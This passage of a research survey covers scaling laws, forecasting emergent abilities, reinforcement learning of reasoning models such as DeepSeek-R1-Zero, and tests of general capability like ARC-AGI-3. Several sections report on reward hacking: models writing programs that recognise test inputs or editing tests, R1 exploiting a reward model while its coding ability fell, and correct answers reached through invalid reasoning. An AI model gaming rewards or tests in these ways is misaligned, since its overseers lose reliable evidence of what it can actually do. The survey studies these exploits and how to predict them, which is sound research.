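AlphaZero, which learns board games by self-play, also scales regularly in some games but not in others. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that its playing strength grows as a power of network size and of compute in Connect Four and Pentago, another game about completing lines. In Checkers and in Oware, a game about capturing seeds, strength rises with network size up to a point and then falls. Oware agents with other settings achieved higher ratings, so these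 agents had not reached perfect play.

Here too, the rules are the likely cause. Connect Four starts with an empty board that can fill up in many ways, so late positions rarely repeat. Checkers and Oware remove pieces, so many different games converge on the same few nearly empty boards. Networks tend to learn the most frequent positions first. A large Oware network has the capacity to learn these endings as well, but it then gets worse at openings. In the largest network, the error on early positions fell at first and later rose again, so it had apparently forgotten some of what it had learned. This weakens its play because openings decide games, while AlphaZero's search can usually find the right move in a simple ending without much help from the network. The explanation is incomplete, though, since removing the late positions from training did not fix the problem.

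A more flexible formula can describe such reversals. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, combine several power laws with smooth "breaks" between them, and report more accurate extrapolations than with simpler formulas. For a single quantity x, such as network size, one break multiplies the original power law by

(1 + (x^c / d)^(1/f))^(−f)

where d sets the position of the break and f its sharpness. If c is 1 and f is 0.1, this factor differs from 1 by only about 0.01 percent when x is half of d. No experiment with agents could measure so small a difference. A forecaster can therefore extrapolate through a gradual bend that has already begun, but small runs give practically no warning of a sharp one.

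### ScaleRL

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models after their main phase of training, typically by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) put more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) into making the results of this training predictable. They called their preferred combination of methods ScaleRL.

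They predicted the later part of a training run from its earlier part. During training, the model regularly attempted 1,000 held-out problems 16 times each, and the researchers fitted its average success rate R to an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, C is the compute used so far, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

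In their standard test, they fitted the curve to results from the first 8,000 GPU-hours, leaving out roughly the first 1,500, and extrapolated it to 16,000. The actual results followed the curve closely. They did the same with a larger run, predicting the result at 100,000 GPU-hours from the first 50,000.

Doubling the compute is a much shorter extrapolation than Zheng and colleagues' factor of 100, and it can be an easy test if the curve has begun to level off. Suppose the success rate starts at 30 percent and has a ceiling of 60 percent, with C_mid at 2,000 GPU-hours and B equal to 1. The curve reaches 54 percent at 8,000 GPU-hours and about 57 percent at 16,000, so a prediction of no change would be off by less than three points.

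The fits were more useful for choosing between methods. Some methods that looked better early had a lower ceiling, so a developer comparing short runs by their latest scores would have picked the wrong one. In one comparison, calculating the model's final outputs with greater numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. But the curve works only for stable methods, and some methods that Khatri and colleagues tried became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours.

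The held-out problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. With small batches, success on them kept rising while scores on other tests stagnated, so even an accurate forecast of the curve could fail to predict how the model would do on other tests. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute and found that both fitted the early results almost perfectly. Extrapolations to twice the compute were reliable for mathematics but varied more for coding and planning.

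### The same score from different strategies

All these methods predict an overall result, or the resources needed to reach one, but not which strategy the agent will use. Different strategies can earn the same score, so researchers can't recover the strategy from the score alone.

In Craftax, for example, the fitted line for performance does not show that agents will take up fighting and then drop it. The researchers discovered this by counting what the agents did. Likewise, someone with a perfect scaling law for CoastRunners could have predicted how many points the boat would score, but not that it would score them by circling in a lagoon. An unusually high forecast might have made the developers suspicious, but they would still have had to guess the reason.

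In hide-and-seek, too, rising Elo ratings for the seekers would not have shown the researchers that box surfing was possible.

To forecast a strategy or an ability, researchers have to name it and measure something related to it before it appears. A few have tried this, mostly with language models.

### Predicting an ability before it appears

An ability is easier to forecast once it has begun to appear. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Performance on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale, even though the average improved smoothly.

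*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) addresses the harder case, in which every available model still performs at chance. The researchers fine-tuned finished models, which here means training them a little further on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models started to succeed while still less capable overall than models that only saw a few examples in their instructions. The more examples used for fine-tuning, the earlier the ability appeared.

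They therefore fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data and estimated where the ability appeared for each amount. They measured a model's stage by its pre-training loss and described performance as

performance = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

B is roughly the level of chance, and E is the loss at which performance begins to rise. They then fitted a curve to the way E changes with the number of examples:

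E = k × (log of the number of examples)^α + C

Following this curve back to the handful of examples that fit in a model's instructions gives a forecast for models without any fine-tuning.

The researchers tested the method on four tasks on which larger models had already succeeded. Using only versions of a model with 3 billion weights, they predicted, to within 0.1, the loss at which each ability would appear. When they withheld the stronger versions, they could still forecast the ability to answer exam questions from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than that ability needed. The factor was 3.9 for mathematical word problems, but only 2.3 for judging grammar and 1.9 for answering common-sense questions.

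That is a short warning, and the test was somewhat generous because the researchers already knew the answers for all four tasks and compared different formulas on those same tasks. They also made a real forecast for a collection of difficult programming problems. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion weights, solved 0.16 percent of them. The researchers predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion weights, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but they could not check this because it would have required a larger model trained on the same data.

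*Small-Scale Experiments* cites evidence that the link between pre-training loss and abilities holds across network designs and sizes, as long as the training data stays the same. Lourie and colleagues add that a predictable trend in one experimental setup doesn't guarantee one in another. A developer who changes the data may therefore have to start the forecast again. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) addresses an easier question. It predicts which of several models will do better on hard reasoning tasks by running them over experts' solutions, but it doesn't predict when an ability will first appear.

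### Warning signs inside a training run

An ability can also appear suddenly during a single run, at a point that varies with the random seed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* links these sudden gains to attention patterns, which determine which earlier words a language model draws on. When the researchers copied the relevant patterns from a model that had just acquired an ability into its previous saved version, that version gained most of the ability. This suggests monitoring the parts of the network that an ability needs, since they may form before the ability appears.

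Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when models would learn to continue a repeated sequence. A model must first develop a component that looks at the previous token before it can develop a second that copies what followed the current token last time. In 30 small models with identical settings, the ability appeared between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. The first component gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15 percent of the time to emergence. Training loss was equally good at ranking the runs by when the ability would appear, but it gave only 50 steps' warning, when the change was practically under way.

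Howe then kept the rule unchanged and tested it on models with a different width and on a different artificial language. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in 19 of 20 runs. The rule failed when he designed a language in which the first component was useful for another purpose. It gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the models could not develop the ability. The false alarms disappeared when he also required some early copying behaviour. The experiments used two-layer networks and an ability whose workings researchers already understood. Researchers rarely have that understanding of the abilities that developers most want to predict.

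Similar work on reinforcement learning tries to predict when models will exploit their reward, which researchers often call reward hacking. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a probe that predicts later exploitation better than the current rate of exploitation does. Models that exploited the reward less than 5 percent of the time but scored high on the probe reached 37 percent twenty steps later, while models that already exploited it 15 to 30 percent of the time but scored low reached only 25 percent.

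Exploits are harder to predict before training starts. *SimHack* (2026) defines an exploit's onset as the first step at which at least half of a model's sampled attempts use the exploit, and shows that the starting model's rate of use is not enough to predict the onset. A model that rarely uses an exploit at first may quickly come to rely on it during training. With the same starting model, changing the learning rate, the task order or the number of attempts per task could greatly alter how exploitation develops.

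EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes an attempt to estimate how often a model uses an exploit while the exploit is still too rare to show up in ordinary samples. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on examples of the exploit. They then prompt the original model with the copy's reasoning, which makes the exploit more likely, and correct the estimate for this. Early in training, the method underestimates the true rate by orders of magnitude. It also needs examples of the exploit, so it could not have revealed the unknown bug in Q*bert.

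## Reasoning behaviour in language models trained by reinforcement learning

The language models in the ScaleRL experiments learned by trial and error, as the Breakout agent did, but they had already learned to predict an enormous amount of human text, whereas a Breakout agent starts with random weights. A Breakout agent has four possible actions, so ten decisions allow about a million different sequences. A language model's actions are tokens, and it may have more than 100,000 to choose from, so ten tokens allow about 10⁵⁰ sequences, nearly all of them meaningless.

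In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, each episode is one answer to a question. The model writes out some reasoning and a final answer, and usually receives a reward only at the end, when a program compares the answer with the known one or runs the model's code against a set of tests. The program doesn't check the reasoning, so the model can write anything before the answer.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

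The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company's researchers made it by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that had only learned to predict text, without first training it on worked examples. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for the format, which required the model to put its reasoning between two markers. The prompt told the model to reason before answering, but nobody told it to check its work or rewarded it for doing so.

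The training method, GRPO, has the model answer each question 16 times and grades every answer against the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Leaving aside the format reward, if 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about how to answer that question.

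After 10,400 training steps, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7 percent. Some early accounts, including *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), put the final average score at 71.0 percent. The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training.

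Partway through training, the model was solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and went back to the original equation. The researchers called this an aha moment for themselves as well. The published passage ends before the final answer, so it doesn't show whether going back helped.

### Rechecking before reinforcement learning

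The rechecking was an unplanned strategy but not a new one. People often recheck their work in writing, and the model had learned from their writing.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested whether DeepSeek-V3-Base checked its own work before any reinforcement learning. They gave it 500 mathematics questions with DeepSeek's own prompt and searched the answers for self-checking, using both a list of key phrases and a second language model to reduce false alarms. The model rechecked its work fairly often, writing "Aha!" in one answer and "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" in another. Nearly all the other base models they tried behaved similarly.

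DeepSeek's researchers suggest that some of this behaviour may have come from the base model's training text, whose web pages included many answers written by OpenAI's models and a great deal of mathematics and code. The Breakout tunnel similarly surprised the agent's designers, although Atari had described it in a manual. But the Breakout agent wasn't trained on the manual, while this model's training text contained many examples of people (and probably other models) correcting themselves.

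Reinforcement learning made rechecking more common. DeepSeek's researchers counted ten reflective words, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that the count rose five- to sevenfold. But Liu and colleagues found that the model's correct answers to mathematics questions also became eight times as long, from 621 characters to 4,965. If the count is per answer, these words may not have become more frequent relative to the length of the text.

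The word "wait" alone is better evidence of a sudden change. The model hardly used it early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it much more after step 8,000. But at step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum answer length, and both answer length and performance jumped. The higher limit may explain some of the sudden increase in "wait", although the first spikes may have come slightly earlier.

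Liu and colleagues also found a flaw in GRPO that can make answers longer without making them better. Standard GRPO divides each answer's adjustment by the answer's length, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens is penalised a tenth as much per token as a wrong answer of 1,000. This is unlikely to fully explain why R1-Zero's answers grew, because the same division favours short correct answers, and its correct and incorrect answers grew by about the same factor.

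It is less clear whether rechecking made the answers more accurate. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 answers from R1-Zero to each of a set of questions on which it sometimes rechecked its work. On nearly half of the questions, the answers with rechecking were no more accurate than those without. The comparison is hard to interpret, since a model might recheck mostly when an attempt is already going badly. A model's wording is also not a reliable sign of self-correction. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites a replication in which the model corrected itself in complex ways without announcing an aha moment.

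### One attempt and 256 attempts

If rechecking was already there, perhaps the ability to solve the problems was too. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

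chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 2 percent chance of solving each of ten test problems on a given attempt. After reinforcement learning, it solves five of them 90 percent of the time and never solves the other five.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 16 | 28% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model does far better than the base model with one attempt per problem, but the base model overtakes it at about 35 attempts and is far ahead at 256. The trained model now solves half of the problems reliably but can no longer solve the other half.

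Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in real models. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on 821 competition-level mathematics problems:

| Training steps | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Researchers used the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME to compare a base model with a version of it that another group had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained model's average accuracy was nearly three times the base model's, but it solved only 19 of the problems at least once, all of them among the 23 that the base model solved at least once. The researchers concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the base model limits what the trained model can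 solve.

The models could have reached some correct answers by luck, because an AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. They had 1,024 attempts at each problem, and random guessing would find the right answer in that many attempts about 64 percent of the time. So the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For each model, they could judge six AIME problems, and they found at least one valid solution to five from the base model and to four from the trained model. The results were similar on programming problems, where guessing is very unlikely to work.

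However, their detailed results include exceptions to their claim that base models consistently overtake trained ones. On an easier set of 500 problems, all six training methods they compared matched or slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts per problem. On the harder set, three of the six did. The clear losses came with longer training.

A high pass@256 is also of limited use to someone who can't tell which of the 256 answers is right. A reliable checker makes the base model's rare successes useful, but without one, a model that is right 28 percent of the time is much more useful than one that is right 10 percent of the time.

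### Tasks the base model never solves

Standard training is unlikely to teach a model to solve a problem it always fails, because GRPO learns only from differences between answers to the same question. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems most in need of new reasoning therefore provide no signal. Yue and colleagues' results may show a limit of this training setup rather than of reinforcement learning in general.

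In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier counterexample, ProRL (2025), in which prolonged training extended a model's range on puzzles that the base model did badly on. But they note that such evidence often comes from large mixtures of training problems, which makes it hard to tell what the model learned and why. They therefore built their own problems from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model had to write sorting programs in a language the researchers had invented, so its training text could not have contained solutions.

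In one family of problems, the task was to write programs that accept any tape containing a given sequence of colours. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. Even a success rate of 1 in 2,000 would have produced about six successes in those 12,800 attempts.

As expected, the model made no progress when trained with a pass-or-fail reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of tests a program passed. The partial score rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, but the model still almost never wrote a fully correct program. They then continued training it with the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 more steps, then rose sharply, and the finished model solved the whole family of problems.

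This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond anything its starting version would produce in a realistic number of attempts. However, on a harder family from the same game, partial credit raised the partial score only a little, and the success rate stayed at zero. Practice on easier problems could replace partial credit, but only if the problems were of the right kind. Training on a related pattern-matching family led to success, while training on an equally difficult family about comparing numbers didn't help.

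A model might gain a new ability by getting better at the parts of a task. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves small steps the base model can already do, until the model can chain them into solutions it could not produce before. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. It has less than a 1 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95 percent, the model has about a 36 percent chance of solving the problem in a single attempt.

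In this example, the base model could already do every step, and training made each one more reliable, yet the solution counts as new by the pass@256 test. The two sides may therefore be describing the same change when problems are long. They still disagree about what happens when the base model can't do one of the steps at all. The Manufactoria experiment can't settle that, because nobody measured which steps the model could do beforehand.

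The long plateau and sudden rise may reflect the scoring, which counts a program that passes nine tests out of ten as a failure and so can hide gradual improvement. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theory in which such plateaus and jumps come from the training process. Both explanations could be partly right.

### Changing 4 percent of the tokens

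In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues looked more directly at what training changes. On 120 AIME problems, they compared a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 base model with a version they had trained by GRPO. They also built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the answer, but the trained model chose the token wherever the two disagreed about the most likely next one.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
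|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

At 256 attempts, the trained model's lead over the base model shrinks to less than one problem, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. The hybrid took only about 4 percent of its tokens from the trained model, but in the main experiment it recovered about 90 percent of the gain on single attempts. Those tokens nearly doubled the length of the average answer.

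The hybrid also beat the trained model at 256 attempts. That difference is probably real, but the hybrid's lead over the base model could be chance. Training therefore seems to have two separable effects. It improves some decisions, and it makes the model's answers more alike, so the model misses some rare solutions. Zhang and colleagues add that none of this shows the training created reasoning unavailable to the base model.

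They also tested rechecking by intervention, which is more informative than counting words. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer and the base model 0.3 times. To test whether the word itself was useful, they forced the base model to write it more often. Inserting "Wait" at places where the trained model tended to use it cut accuracy from 10.0 to 4.5 percent. With a looser rule, all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, did help and recovered 35 percent of the gain.

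So the trained model had learned more than a habit of saying "Wait". Where it stopped to reconsider and what it wrote next were apparently what mattered. This learning is a better reason to take the aha moment seriously than the passage that made it famous, and counting reflective words can't detect it.

The training runs Yue and colleagues studied are better described as making models more reliable than as giving them new abilities. Their conclusion is too strong as a general limit on reinforcement learning, because Sun and colleagues got past that limit with a different reward. Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 32 billion weights, so they provide little evidence about how much the largest models gain.

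### Passing the check without doing the task

A model rewarded for passing tests can earn the reward without solving the problem. It might write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs, or change the tests if it has access to them. These are exploits in the same sense as the boat's circling in CoastRunners. The experiments on predicting reward hacking showed that such exploits can quickly become common in a model that rarely used them at first.

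While training R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek's researchers recorded a clear case of a model learning to earn more reward at the expense of its programming ability. To make R1 more helpful, they used a reward model, a second neural network that scores answers by how much people would probably like them. As training went on, this reward kept rising while R1's performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. The measurement doesn't show which features of the answers earned the extra reward, but it does show that a rising reward doesn't prove rising ability. The researchers limited this kind of reward to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage. They had avoided reward models for mathematics and code from the start because they expected the model to exploit them.

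Checking against a known answer is safer, but a model can still reach the right answer through invalid reasoning. When Yue and colleagues checked solutions to six AIME problems by hand, the trained model had reached the right answer to two of them without a single valid solution. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that rewarding only the final answer doesn't ensure that the written reasoning contributed to it, or that a reader could use the reasoning to verify it. This matters for supervising models by reading their reasoning.

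R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese within a single piece of reasoning, which its reward did nothing to discourage. The mixing was unplanned, but it was not an exploit, since it took advantage of no flaw. When the researchers added a reward for sticking to one language while training a smaller model, the model's reasoning became easier to read and its programming got slightly worse.

### Comparison with Breakout

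For both game-playing agents and language models, the designers chose a reward and training produced behaviour that earned it. Training also depends on early success in both. The DQN scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge because it never reached a reward, and GRPO fails on Manufactoria for the same reason. Partial credit helps by rewarding the model for progress before it solves the whole problem.

The biggest difference between the Breakout agent and a language model is the starting point. The Breakout agent had to find the tunnel through its own play, so its designers could be sure it had not copied the idea. A language model has already learned from a large body of text, so researchers have to test the base model many times before calling a behaviour new. Yue and colleagues describe this pretraining as both a help and a hindrance. It lets the model find rewards among an astronomical number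 of possible answers, but it also keeps the search close to familiar text, because an answer that strays far from it is usually nonsense and gets no reward.

A language model is also much closer to a general agent than DeepMind's Atari networks, each of which was trained on a single game. R1-Zero attempted mathematics, programming and science questions with one network. But its training didn't improve everything. On a test of open-ended requests, R1-Zero scored 53.6 percent, while DeepSeek-V3, trained more conventionally from the same base model, scored 85.5 percent.

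Sun and colleagues measured transfer more carefully. They trained a model to write programs that simulate a bouncing ball, using six types of simple problem, such as a rotating box or a ball under gravity. After training, it solved 60 to 70 percent of problems that combined two types it had only seen separately, up from almost none before. The *ToyBox* agents, by comparison, could not finish a tunnel in a different column. But the model's success rate fell below 10 percent on the hardest versions of the familiar types, and it stayed near zero on problems that needed a different approach, such as recognising that a ball's path would repeat forever.

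## Whether surprises are evidence of general capability

People who take the Breakout tunnel as a sign of general intelligence rarely spell out the argument. It needs something like these premises:

1. The agent found a strategy that its designers had not planned.
2. Finding the strategy took some ability, such as planning.
3. That ability is general, so it would help the agent with other tasks too.
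4. More scale brings more of the ability.

If all of them hold, larger agents of the same kind should become generally capable.

Hardly anyone disputes that the tunnel was unplanned. It is less clear that a language model's strategy is unplanned, because the model's training text may have included examples of it. DeepSeek's model, for instance, had been trained on text in which people recheck their work.

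It is less clear that the tunnel took planning. The DQN never predicted where the ball would go, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues' evolution strategy found the same trick without estimating future rewards. AlphaGo searched ahead before it played move 37, so that move did take planning.

The tests of transfer are evidence against the premise that the ability is general. The *ToyBox* agents could not reliably finish a tunnel in an unfamiliar column, and the hide-and-seek agents, which had built shelters over hundreds of millions of games, had no head start at enclosing a cylinder. The *ToyBox* results are also evidence against the premise about scale, since the agent with five times the training still favoured one spot.

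So the argument fails for the tunnel, but its conclusion could still be true for other reasons. Its truth depends partly on whether "general" describes the training method, the trained agent or the whole line of research. The Atari work produced a general method but no general agents, though a line of research can lead to general systems even if none of its early agents were general.

### From Go to mathematics

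AlphaGo's successors strengthen the case for a general method. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from random play, without human games, and AlphaZero extended the approach to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, given only the rules. In *From games to biology and beyond*, an essay for the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, Hassabis (2026) recalls that AlphaZero mastered chess in hours and beat Stockfish, then among the best specialised chess programs.

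He calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. It combines AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search with language models to prove mathematical statements written in a formal language. A computer can check each step of such a proof, just as it can use the rules of Go to determine who won a game. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. In 2025, an advanced version of Deep Think, a mode of Google's Gemini models that reasons at length, reached the gold-medal standard.

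The later systems resemble AlphaGo less closely. AlphaZero uses AlphaGo's approach almost unchanged, and AlphaProof adds language models to it. Hassabis says only that Deep Think's approach was "inspired by AlphaGo", without explaining which parts it kept.

The successes in Go, formal proof and programming also came where a computer can judge the result and the system can practise easily, which limits how general the method is. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a similar limit on current reasoning models. It argues that they can automate a field if the underlying model knows enough about it and the answers can be checked exactly. Those conditions cover a lot of valuable work, but they exclude most hiring decisions, for example.

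Hassabis says move 37 showed that a program could go beyond imitating experts, and signalled that the techniques were ready for real scientific problems. He lists later systems, including AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won him and John Jumper a share of a Nobel Prize, and AlphaEvolve, which found a new way to multiply matrices.

This argument has some problems. Hassabis runs the company, and he chose his examples knowing how they had turned out. A fair count would include the projects that borrowed from AlphaGo and failed. The link to AlphaFold is also loose, since the essay describes both problems as having a vast number of possibilities but doesn't describe a shared algorithm. He also calls move 37 decisive, although it barely changes later Go programs' evaluations of the position.

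More importantly, AlphaZero and AlphaProof would have inherited AlphaGo's training method and search even if AlphaGo had beaten Lee with only conventional moves. This lineage is decent evidence that the research contributed to more general systems, but the surprising move does not strengthen that evidence.

Hassabis concedes that DeepMind's scientific models are "highly specialized" and fall short of true invention. For that, he says, a system would have to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go, not just a new strategy for playing it. He set almost the same standard for the Atari program in 2015.

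### The ring attack on Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first published in 2022, gives reason to doubt that even a superhuman Go program has a general grasp of Go. It describes an attacking program trained solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs.

In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker leads KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a smaller enemy group, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo detects the danger too late. More search time doesn't solve the problem, since *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the attack can win even when KataGo uses ten million simulations per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

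KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the result. An attacker given some further training won 65 percent of its games against the December 2023 version. The developer also added positions from the new attacks. Another attacker then learned to bring about a larger, oblong ring, and won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 version, which was using 65,536 simulations per move. The researchers note that a human can easily handle these shapes.

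The attackers had an advantage because they trained against KataGo specifically, and few human champions would do well against someone who had secretly practised against them for months. The extra training also helped KataGo somewhat, since the original attack had won more often. But a person who had lost several games to a ring would start to watch for rings of any size. KataGo got better against the rings it had trained on but remained vulnerable to a bigger one, much like the *ToyBox* agents that favoured certain columns.

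KataGo is still far better than any human against opponents who play normally. An agent can therefore be superhuman at a task without having learned some of the simple, general rules a human would use to do it.

### Training on very many tasks

Each of these agents trained on a single game, so training did little to reward skills that would work elsewhere. An obvious remedy is to train one agent on so many tasks that memorising solutions stops being useful.

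DeepMind trained agents on a wide variety of tasks in XLand, a simulated 3D world. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes how a program generates each task by combining a game, a world to play it in and, in many cases, other players. A thousand games, a thousand worlds and ten sets of players would make ten million tasks. The trained agents could play new games without further training.

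DeepMind took the idea further with the Adaptive Agent, or AdA, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). The agent attempted each task several times in a row, and the researchers reset the world between attempts but not the agent's memory. They also added rules about what objects do (for example, two objects might turn into a third when they touch) and sometimes hid these rules from the agent. An agent that uses its first attempt to find out what the objects do can get more reward on later attempts, so training favours experimentation. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning because the agent learns over many tasks how to learn each new one. After training, AdA could adapt to a new task within a few attempts, with no change to its weights.

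This is good evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning can only produce specialists, but it is limited because AdA's new tasks used the same controls and physics as its training tasks and recombined familiar kinds of objects and rules. AdA would presumably do badly at Breakout. Still, its agents became more general because of the variety of their training tasks, a kind of scale the Breakout agents never had.

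### A test with unfamiliar games

A harder test would use games that have little in common with each other or with anything the agent has seen. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, built ARC-AGI-3 for this purpose. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets a few keys to press or cells to click but no instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Most of the games are secret, and the Foundation deliberately made them unlike the 25 it published.

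To score well, an agent must work things out quickly:

score for a level = (actions a human needed / actions the agent needed)²

The human figure comes from players who were somewhat better than typical, on their first try. An agent that needs twice as many actions as these players gets 25 percent for the level. One that needs five times as many gets 4 percent, and the test stops it soon after that. Later levels also count for more, and in a five-level game the last counts five times as much as the first.

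Under these rules, an agent that finished only the first level of every game, using five times as many actions as a human, would score about 0.27 percent. The best model at launch in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, humans can solve 100 percent of the games, but this means at least two out of ten testers finished each one, so a typical person would score lower.

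Scores then rose quickly. The mid-2026 figures below come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the latest from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-year | 7.8% | 38.3% |
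| Claude Opus 5 | Mid-year | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | By December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By December | 81.2% | – |

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. A person under these conditions would have to leave themselves a note after every move and then forget everything else. The adapted setup keeps the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long.

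The adapted score seems fair. Nobody told the model how to play, and people who use these models for real work can use the same settings. Chollet, quoted by The Decoder, accepts general settings that any customer can use but rules out software that contains knowledge about the test. The standard score is better for comparing different companies' models. The 30-point gap between the two scores shows how much of GPT-6.2 Astra's ability at these games depends on keeping its train of thought.

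Part of the rise may reflect the scoring, as in the dispute over emergence. Squaring the ratio keeps scores low until an agent is nearly as efficient as a person, and an unfinished level scores zero. Other evidence also suggests that the March scores understated what the models could do. In *DiG-bench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of five text games modelled on public ARC-AGI-3 games, although it had scored only 0.4 percent on the real test. *DiG-bench* also did not find that humans were more efficient than models on the text versions, as they are on the original games. The text versions couldn't reproduce the spatial puzzles exactly, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the difficulty lay in seeing what was on the grid.

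The Foundation disagrees about the cause. On a variant of one game, it found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero without added software and 97.1 percent with software built by researchers at Duke University, though the model had access to the same grids in both cases. On another game, the model scored zero with or without the software. The Foundation concluded that perception was not the obstacle, and that software that helps with some games may not help with others.

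A bigger worry is that companies may have prepared their models for the test. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer could generate huge numbers of similar games and train on those. There is some evidence that something similar happened with the Foundation's earlier puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 once used the puzzles' code for colours in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the code. Outsiders can't check whether companies prepared their models this way in 2026. The secret games are unlike the published ones, which makes such preparation harder but not impossible.

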